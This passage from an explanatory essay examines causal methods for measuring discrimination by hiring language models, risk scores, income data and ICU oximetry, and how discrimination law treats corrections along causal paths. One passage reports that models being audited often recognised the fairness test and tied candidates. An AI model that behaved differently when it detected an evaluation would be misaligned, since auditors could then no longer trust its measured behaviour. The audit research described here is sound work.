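Researchers have used these methods to study hiring software, criminal risk scores, incomes and intensive care. Several studies attach legal labels such as "disparate treatment" to the effects they estimate, but none shows that a court would classify the system the same way. In PopResume, the most detailed causal audit of language models that score job applicants, even the label "direct" probably reflects how the effect was measured rather than how the models behave.

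### PopResume

For PopResume, published in March 2026, Yu and colleagues aimed to create CVs in which sex and race are related to education, experience and address as they are in the American population. They took the sex, race, age, state and education of workers aged 18 to 44 in a 2023 census survey, and estimated their years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew first names from official records for the person's sex and age, and surnames from census figures for the person's race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a CV with fictional schools.

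The 60,884 CVs are for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Four language models read the CVs as text and scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Four vision-language models scored images of the same CVs, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. With five occupations, three formats, four models per format and two characteristics, there are 120 cases.

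In each case, Yu and colleagues estimated a direct effect and two indirect ones. The job-related path runs through education and experience, and the proxy path through name and state. The size of each indirect effect can depend on which path the analyst changes first, so they averaged the two orders. They counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero:

| Pattern (a case can fit more than one) | Cases |
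|---|---|
| direct effect, although the CV does not state the characteristic | 49 of 80 |
| direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| job-related path only | 6 of 120 |
| proxy path only | 6 of 120 |
| both indirect paths | 53 of 120 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored male accountants 2.3 points higher overall than female ones. Yu and colleagues divide this gap into a direct effect of 3.4 points favouring men, an effect of 2.0 points favouring men through education and experience, and an effect of 3.0 points favouring women through name and state. Among software developers, the job-related path favoured men by between 1.4 and 2.8 points in all four language models. An employer facing an indirect discrimination claim would have to justify such a difference.

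### How a characteristic missing from the CV can have a direct effect

The 49 direct effects are puzzling because, in the CVs Yu and colleagues made, sex affects the text only through first name, education, experience and state, and race affects it only through surname, education, experience and state. If two applicants have the same name, age, state, education and experience, their CVs can differ only by chance, such as in which fictional school they attended. An analyst who held all those facts fixed would have to find a direct effect of zero.

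Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer the characteristic from names or education and then use it. But under their definitions, an effect through a name belongs to the proxy path, and an effect through education belongs to the job-related path.

A more likely explanation is in the paper's appendix. Yu and colleagues grouped the exact values to make the estimates more stable. They sorted first names by the age group each name suggested and by whether it was typical of men, women or neither. They classed surnames as Asian, Black, White or neutral, and reduced the states to four regions and seven levels of education to three. But the language models read the exact values, so any difference between men and women within a group counts as a direct effect.

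Associate's and bachelor's degrees, for instance, are in the same group. Suppose a model scores CVs only on education, giving 60 points for a bachelor's degree and 50 for an associate's. If 80% of the women in this group and 60% of the men have a bachelor's degree, the women average 58 points and the men 56. The estimated direct effect would be two points in favour of women, although the model responds only to education. Recording a mediator in bands causes the same error.

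Separating the effect of sex from that of first names is also hard, because the analysis must compare men and women with the same type of name, and few men have names typical of women. The estimates depend heavily on those few men, which may be why some direct effects are much larger than the total effect. For accountants scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the estimated direct effect favors men by 5.3 points and the estimated indirect effect, through name and state, favors women by 6.2 points, but the total effect is only 1.1 points.

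The total effect does not depend on the grouping. If grouping adds a point to the direct effect, it must take a point from the indirect effect, so it can make two effects appear to cancel out. Yu and colleagues describe six cases as discrimination masked by cancellation, including GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers. There, the direct effect is 0.88 points in women's favor, the indirect effect is 0.85 points in men's favor, and the total is almost zero. A measurement error would produce the same pattern if the model treated men and women alike.

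Chance alone would produce only about four direct effects in 80 tests at this level, so it cannot explain all 49. But the effects have no consistent direction. Of the 26 that concern sex, 15 favour men and 11 favour women. Of the 23 that concern race, 13 favour white applicants and 10 favour everyone else. In 32 of the 49 cases the effect is less than one point out of 100, and the smallest is 0.03 points.

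Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on a model with a known bias. They could start with a formula that scores only education. If the method showed a direct effect of sex for that formula, the grouping would have caused it.

The models may still discriminate. A language model that gives lower scores to applicants with women's names treats them worse because of a sign of their sex. A British tribunal might well call that direct discrimination, as it would if a manager did the same. PopResume assigns this effect to the proxy path and discusses it under disparate impact. So some of the effects it classes as indirect could be direct discrimination in law, while those it calls "direct" probably are not.

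### Photos

With a photo, sex and race can affect the score without going through the recorded variables, so a real direct effect becomes possible. Yu and colleagues report that photos noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. But in 8 of the 20 pairs for sex, the estimated direct effect was smaller with the photo than without it.

The most convincing case is InternVL2-8B's scoring of construction labourers. The direct effect in favour of men was 0.1 points without photos and 7.4 with them. The total effect also rose, from 0.1 to 7.2 points, which grouping cannot explain. The model clearly responded to something in the photos, although Yu and colleagues point out that the image generator may have varied hairstyles or glasses along with sex.

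### Experiments that swap names

The models in PopResume date from 2023 to 2025. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from a simpler design, in which researchers change only the name on a CV. Economists developed it to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious applicants with names common among white Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

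*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs whose CVs differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of these results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear difference.

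More decisions changed with the applicant's name than these averages show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the White-coded applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 443. An auditor can count both because software can decide the same application twice, which employers in the past could not. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing the name changed the decision in 15% of pairs, although the net gap was only three percentage points. Some of these changes may not be about race, since swapping one White-coded name for another might also change some decisions.

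*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black-coded and White-coded names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

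When a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The models often recognised the test. When shown the same CV under four names, they ranked all four equally, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually described a fairness test. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so a tie does not mean that a model was hiding a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on CVs of varying quality, for which the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

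Vohra and Ravikiran's result does not prove that the models treat everyone equally. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. When they added artificial disparities to the data, their method reliably detected large ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

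### Why the two designs can disagree

Both PopResume and the study by Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. In the study by Gao and colleagues, which changed only the name, the model favoured applicants with Black-coded names by three percentage points. In PopResume, the total effect of race favoured white applicants in three occupations and non-white applicants in one, with no clear difference for nurses.

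Both results can be right. In PopResume, white accountants gained 2.4 points through education and experience but lost 1.3 through name and state. A name-swap experiment gives both applicants the same education and experience, so it cannot detect the gain. The studies also compare different groups and convey race differently. Gao and colleagues used distinctively Black and white first names and surnames, while PopResume compares white people with everyone else and conveys race only through surnames.

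Changing only the name on a CV is close to the comparison in a direct discrimination claim, and it needs no assumptions about why groups differ in experience. But it can miss indirect discrimination completely, as changing only the ethnic group on an application would in the hiring example. PopResume's design can detect gaps that come from neutral rules, but the analyst has to model how education, experience and address depend on sex and race.

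Names also signal race imprecisely. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles for Vohra and Ravikiran, warns that names suggest social class as well as race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely indicates just one attribute, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) treats its racial labels as descriptions of names, not of people. An employer could argue that its software had reacted to class, which British equality law does not protect.

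A CV's prose can also reveal race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research in which models discriminated by dialect, and a study of nine models in which the prose of CVs without identifying details still revealed their writers' demographics. Neither name swaps nor PopResume can test for this, because a name swap leaves the prose unchanged and PopResume's rules write every CV in the same style.

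### COMPAS and an American pay gap

Causal modellers have also decomposed disparities in older data about decisions that nobody can rerun, such as the nine-point gap between COMPAS's high-risk rates for non-white and white people. With the usual graph, in which age and sex are confounders and criminal record is a mediator, *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates that the high-risk rate among white people was 2.6 points lower than it would have been with the whole population's mix of ages and sexes. Age accounts for about 85% of this difference.

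How the gap divides into separate effects depends on the causal graph. Rho and colleagues note that prior offences and the seriousness of the charge could be either confounders or mediators. Part of the gap would count as a spurious effect if they are confounders, but as an indirect effect if they are mediators.

The direct effect is more doubtful. Plečko and Bareinboim found one in the COMPAS data and concluded that the predictions "clearly violate the disparate treatment doctrine". But as *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) points out, COMPAS did not use race as an input, and its developers trained it on more features than the public data contain. Plečko and Bareinboim's structural criterion rules out direct discrimination if race is not an input to the decision. The effect more likely comes from the missing features, just as an unrecorded mediator made the bonus look larger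 in the hiring example. Disparate treatment also generally requires intent.

The conclusion about COMPAS follows from a general procedure in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, in which Plečko and Bareinboim treat any statistically significant direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. They also applied it to 2018 census data on American government employees, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women. After allowing for age, race, nationality, family status, education and some details of the work, they estimated a direct effect of $9,980. That figure includes the effect of any difference between men and women that is missing from the data. It might give a claimant a reason to investigate, but it does not identify an employer who paid a woman less than a comparable man.

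### Two results from the Adult data

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, analysed the Adult dataset of American census records twice. Both analyses measure how much likelier women are than men to have an income of $50,000 or less, but they use different confounders and mediators:

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
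| Confounders | education | family relationship, native country |
| Mediators | weekly hours | weekly hours, occupation |
| Total gap | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct part | about 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Indirect part | about 3 points together with the spurious part | 1.0 points |
| Spurious part | | 16.8 points |

(The total gap does not depend on the choice of confounders and mediators, so the difference between 19 and 17.4 probably comes from how they prepared the data.)

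It is not safe to conclude from the first analysis that most of the gap is direct discrimination, although an expert could cite it as evidence of that. Nor is it safe to conclude from the second that there is "no substantial discrimination", as Berarducci and colleagues do. The only mediator in the first analysis is weekly hours, so the 16 points include the effects of occupation and everything else that differs between men and women with the same education and hours. Treating education as a confounder also assumes that sex has no effect on it.

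The second analysis has a more basic problem. Family relationship cannot be a confounder, because a married person's sex determines whether the value is "husband" or "wife". The method also has to compare men and women with the same value, and the data include hardly any women recorded as "husband". Classing relationship as a mediator would probably turn most of the spurious effect into an indirect one, but the data would still lack the people needed for these comparisons.

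Even with a well-chosen graph, these results would not establish that any particular employer had discriminated. The people in the Adult data worked for many different employers, and their incomes reflect their own choices as well as their employers' decisions. A court would need to know which employer had treated a woman less favourably or applied a rule that put women at a disadvantage.

### Oxygen readings in intensive care

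Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin and tend to overestimate it in people with dark skin, so doctors may underestimate how much help these patients need. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) estimated how these errors affect decisions about invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

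They treated sex, age and earlier illnesses as confounders. One group of mediators contained laboratory results and vital signs. The other contained the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen measurement from a blood sample, and the difference between the two. To isolate the oxygen path, they compared Black patients' expected treatment with the treatment they would have received if their oxygen measurements had been those of a white patient with the same other results:

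| Data | Admissions | Effect on the rate of ventilation | Effect on its duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (hospitals across the United States) | 37,222 | −0.21 percentage points | +2.3 hours |
| MIMIC-IV (one hospital in Boston) | 4,897 | −0.46 percentage points | +7.4 hours |

The oxygen path made little difference to whether Black patients received ventilation, but it was associated with longer treatment for those who did. An analysis that ignored the laboratory results and vital signs could exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

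These figures may partly reflect real differences in patients' oxygen levels, not just the device's error, because the oxygen path includes the measurement from the blood sample. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the oxygen measurements and the other test results, although an unrecorded complication could easily do so. The narrow confidence interval for the 2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) accounts for sampling error but not for a mistake in the causal graph.

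Zhang, Jung and their co-authors call their measure a "direct effect" because race affects the oxygen measurements without acting through the other test results. A court would be more likely to treat a hospital's use of the same oximeter for everyone as a neutral practice and consider it under indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Black patients would have to show that the practice put them at a disadvantage. The number of extra hours on a ventilator does not establish that, because the longer treatment might have been unnecessary or might have been what they needed.

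## Whether correcting a model along causal paths is beneficial and lawful

An employer that cannot justify part of its gap has to change its software. It can abolish the bonus and stop using region. Experience is harder to correct for, because the employer wants to know who is experienced, but the groups differ in experience because of past exclusion. Causal modellers have proposed ways to keep the useful information and remove the effect of the exclusion. Critics argue that such corrections can leave everyone worse off, and some corrections may themselves be direct discrimination.

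### Replacing a record with a counterfactual one

The developer uses a causal model to estimate what an applicant's features would have been if her ethnic group had not affected them along the forbidden paths. The software then bases its decision on these estimates instead of her real record.

In the earlier model, group B averages four years of experience and group A seven, so the developer would add three years to a group B applicant's experience, entering eight years for someone who has five. If the employer can justify using experience, the developer leaves the years unchanged and equalises only the bonus.

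Such methods usually require the user to supply a causal graph. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement in *FairPFN*. They trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal mechanisms. For each mechanism, they generated a dataset in which a protected characteristic could affect the features and the outcome, then generated the outcomes again without the characteristic's influence. The network learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. It can make predictions for a new dataset without further training, and the user only has to specify which column contains the protected characteristic.

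On records of American law students and on the Adult census data, the protected characteristic's average effect on FairPFN's predictions was below one percentage point, and the predictions were about as accurate as an uncorrected model's. For some individuals, changing the characteristic had a larger effect, moving predictions by up to 5 points for the law students and up to 20 points in the census data.

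These results depend on the causal graphs that Robertson and colleagues assumed for the two datasets. Different causal models can also fit the same data, and FairPFN does not solve this problem. It averages over explanations like those in its training data, where nothing influences both the protected characteristic and the other variables. When Robertson and colleagues tested it on data that broke this assumption, it behaved like an uncorrected model. The hiring example breaks the assumption too, because family history shaped both ethnic group and region. FairPFN is also designed to remove the characteristic's whole effect, so an employer could not exempt a justified experience rule from the correction.

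*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user choose which causal paths to correct. In the paper's example, an analyst wants to test an employment service using stories about fictional job applicants written by a language model. She gives the model each applicant's sex and age and asks it to generate their education, employment and salary. She wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that run through education.

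The method uses survey data to estimate how these variables are related, then corrects the data along the chosen paths. It corrects one feature at a time, in causal order, and keeps each person's rank among similar people. Finally, it draws a set of values from the corrected data and prompts the language model to write a story that contains them.

Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on three American surveys and an artificial population. When they removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects together, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they permitted the paths through education, a larger salary gap remained, as intended. The method set the values and the language models only wrote stories around them, so the models themselves had not become fairer.

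The method needs representative population data and a credible causal graph. It also treats all confounders as a block, so a user could not remove the effect of region and keep that of age. Permitting a single mediator can be difficult too. Suppose landlords keep group B out of the capital, and living there helps people gain experience. The user would have to permit region as well, or make stronger assumptions, to be sure of identifying the effect through experience. An employer that can justify using experience but not region would need the stronger assumptions.

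### Whether counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that much of this causal work is unnecessary. If they are right, a developer could achieve counterfactual fairness just by equalising the groups' selection rates.

Half of their argument is uncontroversial. A counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors that the characteristic does not affect. If these factors are also statistically independent of the characteristic, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Bhadane and colleagues prove this for the Berkeley example without confounding, and Kusner and colleagues described a similar connection earlier, in an appendix to their original paper. An auditor who is confident there is no confounding can therefore treat a gap in selection rates as proof that a system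 is not counterfactually fair. With confounding, a gap is no longer proof. In the hiring graph, software that uses only region is counterfactually fair, although it shortlists more of group A.

The dispute is about the converse, that any predictor with equal rates across groups is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter take such a predictor and build a causal model in which the prediction itself is the background factor. Changing a person's group in that model cannot change the prediction, so the predictor is counterfactually fair by construction. Silva, who co-wrote the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause.

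His counterexample can be adapted to hiring. A developer scores applicants by how far their experience is above or below their own group's average. If experience follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether the scores are counterfactually fair depends on the correlation, ρ, between the experience a person would have in group B and the experience the same person would have in group A. For a group B applicant with w years, the expected experience in group A is

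$$E[W_{x_1} \mid X=0, W=w] = 7 + \rho\,(w - 4)$$

With w = 5, this is 8 years if ρ is 1, 7.5 years if ρ is 0.5, and 7 years if ρ is 0. Every applicant stays exactly as far above or below average, and so keeps the same score, only if ρ is 1. The correction from five years to eight assumes that ρ is 1, but even an experiment would not reveal ρ, because nobody can observe the same person's experience in both groups.

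Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva about whether an analyst may choose the causal model. They accept that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed, but they consider a developer who is free to build one. Silva replies that the equivalence between equal rates and counterfactual fairness then comes from strong causal assumptions, not from the equal rates. His position is safer for a court, because an expert who could choose any model could certify software that selects carefully from group A and at random from group B, as long as the rates were equal.

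### The welfare objection

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise a different objection, which applies even if the causal model is correct. They consider a college with a limited number of places that sees only applicants' race and test scores. One racial group, called group B here, has had fewer educational opportunities, so its members are less prepared on average and have lower scores. The value of admitting an applicant with the record v is

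$$u(v) = P(T_{Y=1}=1 \mid v) + \lambda(1 - X)$$

The probability is the applicant's chance of graduating if the college admits her. The number λ, which is zero or more, is the extra value a decision-maker places on admitting someone from group B. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if some other policy that needs no more places is better for every decision-maker in the family, whatever their λ.

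In a simulated pool of 100,000 college applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more people from group B. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it required the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score.

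A smaller example shows why such a lottery is a poor policy. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 100 places. Sixty applicants from group A and 40 from group B are well prepared and have an 80% chance of graduating, while the others have a 40% chance. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and the college can expect 60 graduates. If the college instead admits the best-prepared 49 from group A and 51 from group B, it can expect about 76 graduates and has about one more student from group B than under the lottery.

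The lottery follows from the definition, which requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of all the people she might have been in the other group. Suppose the college is certain to admit a high scorer from group A. She might have had any score in group B, so the average is 100% only if the college admits everyone in group B. But then the college must also admit a low scorer from group A, who might also have had any score in group B. If there are not enough places for everyone, the same reasoning applies to the highest chance any applicant has, so all applicants must have that chance.

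The argument fails if belonging to group B lowers everyone's score by the same number of points. Each applicant then has only one possible score in the other group, and the college can satisfy the definition by setting group B's cut-off that many points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a shift is rare in practice, but the correction from five years of experience to eight assumes one. Whether counterfactual fairness leads to a workable correction or to a lottery can therefore depend on an assumption that no data can confirm.

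Their more general theorem does not require a lottery. It covers path-specific definitions, including counterfactual fairness, and two causal criteria that resemble equalised odds. The main conditions are:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about λ.
- The applicants' values vary continuously, so no large block of applicants has exactly the same value.
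- Each group contains some applicants worth admitting.

Under these and some technical conditions, every policy that satisfies one of the definitions is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every possible population, in the same sense as in the Fair Prediction Theorem. The theorem does not show how much better the alternative is, so the loss may be small. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the objection is not limited to causal definitions.

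### Welfare and legal duties

A defender of causal corrections can reply that discrimination law does not require employers or colleges to maximise welfare. A rejected applicant with a good direct discrimination claim wins even if the policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class. The theorem also does not cover people who value equal treatment for its own sake, because it considers only preferences about graduation and the number of students from group B.

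The better policy may also be illegal. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that an efficient policy ranks applicants within each group and sets a cut-off for each. To admit more people from group B than a common cut-off would, the college must accept a lower value of P(T<sub>Y=1</sub>=1 | v) from them. In the example with 100 places, it admits 11 less-prepared applicants from group B and rejects 11 well-prepared applicants from group A. A court could easily find that this discriminates against the 11 it rejects.

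The welfare objection is stronger in indirect discrimination cases, because a tribunal assessing proportionality has to consider a rule's benefits as well as its harm. An employer could reasonably object to a correction that made its software almost useless and did little for group B.

Another reply is that biased data may make fairness seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* considers data that are biased because of how people entered the dataset. A bank, for example, may have repayment records only for people it selected partly by race and financial history. Under certain conditions, the best counterfactually fair predictor for the biased data is also the most accurate predictor for a population without that selection. One condition is that the characteristic does not affect the outcome. In the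 college example, lost opportunities do reduce group B's chance of graduating, so the condition is not met and this reply does not refute the theorem.

### Corrections that need the protected characteristic

The software has to use the applicant's membership of group B to change her five years of experience to eight. It would then rank her above someone from group A with seven years. He could complain that the software would have credited him with ten years if he had belonged to group B. The employer has replaced an indirect effect with a direct one, and so has lost the defence of justification in Britain and the EU.

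Other corrections avoid this problem. The employer can abolish the bonus, drop region or require three years' experience instead of five without knowing any applicant's ethnic group. It will still need data on ethnic group to measure the effect of these changes. Regoli and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lets developers process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary for "bias detection and correction", but this does not permit treating applicants differently because of that data.

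### *Ricci* and *Students for Fair Admissions*

American law is particularly strict about race-based corrections. Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests according to race. Scoring applicants relative to their own racial group, as in Silva's counterexample, would probably break that rule if a court treated the software as a test.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which concerned New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam results, sets a high standard of evidence for other race-based responses to a disparity. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for immediate promotion were all white. The Supreme Court of the United States accepted that these figures were enough to begin a disparate impact claim. To justify discarding the results, however,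 the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity. Similarly, to justify a race-based correction, a developer who had measured a gap, and even shown that it runs through experience, would also need evidence about whether experience matters for the job.

The Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII and left open whether the city had also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* (2009) predicted that a later case would resolve the conflict between that guarantee and disparate impact law. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 relies on the same conflict.

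In *Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants because of race is a disadvantage for others. The same is true of a shortlist with a fixed number of places. Although the case was not about employers, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that its general statements about equal protection may affect other kinds of affirmative action.

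### Positive action in Europe

EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic, but the CJEU has set strict limits on preferences in hiring. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate's circumstances and could still choose the man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

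The British rule is similar. Section 159 of the *Equality Act 2010* lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if she is as qualified as the other candidate and the preference is proportionate. The employer cannot have a general policy of preferring that group.

Software that automatically raises every group B applicant's score would fail these tests. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than, for example, 0.05 as equally qualified, and use group membership only to choose between them. A person would still have to review each case and be able to overrule the preference. Even this may be risky in Britain, where an employment tribunal in *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019) ruled against a police force that had treated everyone who passed an interview as equally qualified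 and then applied positive action.

Many corrections may not need the positive action exception. Weerts and colleagues argue that lawyers who call every correction positive action wrongly assume that the uncorrected software is neutral. In the earlier example of software trained on biased ratings, correcting the ratings would stop the software from repeating the managers' discrimination without giving group B a preference.

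The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar approach in 2023. The dating app Breeze asked whether it could change its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

A causal graph can help distinguish preventing discrimination from positive action. If ethnic group affects the managers' ratings but not the workers' performance, correcting the ratings makes the data more accurate. If past exclusion has left group B with less experience, crediting its members with extra years compensates them for a real disadvantage and looks more like positive action. The employer cannot tell from the data alone which has happened, and would need other evidence, such as performance measures that do not depend on the managers' opinions.

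### Changing a model before anyone applies

The timing of a correction may also matter. New Haven discarded its exam results after candidates had studied for and taken the exam. Before the exam, the company that designed it had deliberately included extra minority firefighters in its survey of what the job involved, so that the questions would not unintentionally favour white candidates. The Court did not object to this, and said that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity.

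A developer can likewise compare several models and choose one that predicts performance well with less disparity. Because this happens before any model is used, nobody loses a result they have already earned. If the chosen model doesn't use ethnic group, it also treats applicants with the same record the same way. The law professor Pauline Kim, whom Weerts and colleagues cite, argues that using a protected characteristic only in training should not usually raise legal concerns. For example, a developer might include more records from group B in the training data, which could make predictions for group B more accurate without making those for group A any worse.

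But the new model may reject some people whom the old one would have shortlisted. In Britain, such a person would struggle to bring a direct discrimination claim if the software would also have rejected a group B applicant with the same record. He would have a better case if the developer had trained the model to equalise selection rates and the model had done so by rewarding a proxy for group B. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model forced to equalise rates between groups with different outcomes can contain a "hidden" quota. In the United States, an employer that dropped its region rule to shortlist more of group B could be liable to applicants from the capital if the courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view of race-neutral changes made for a racial purpose.
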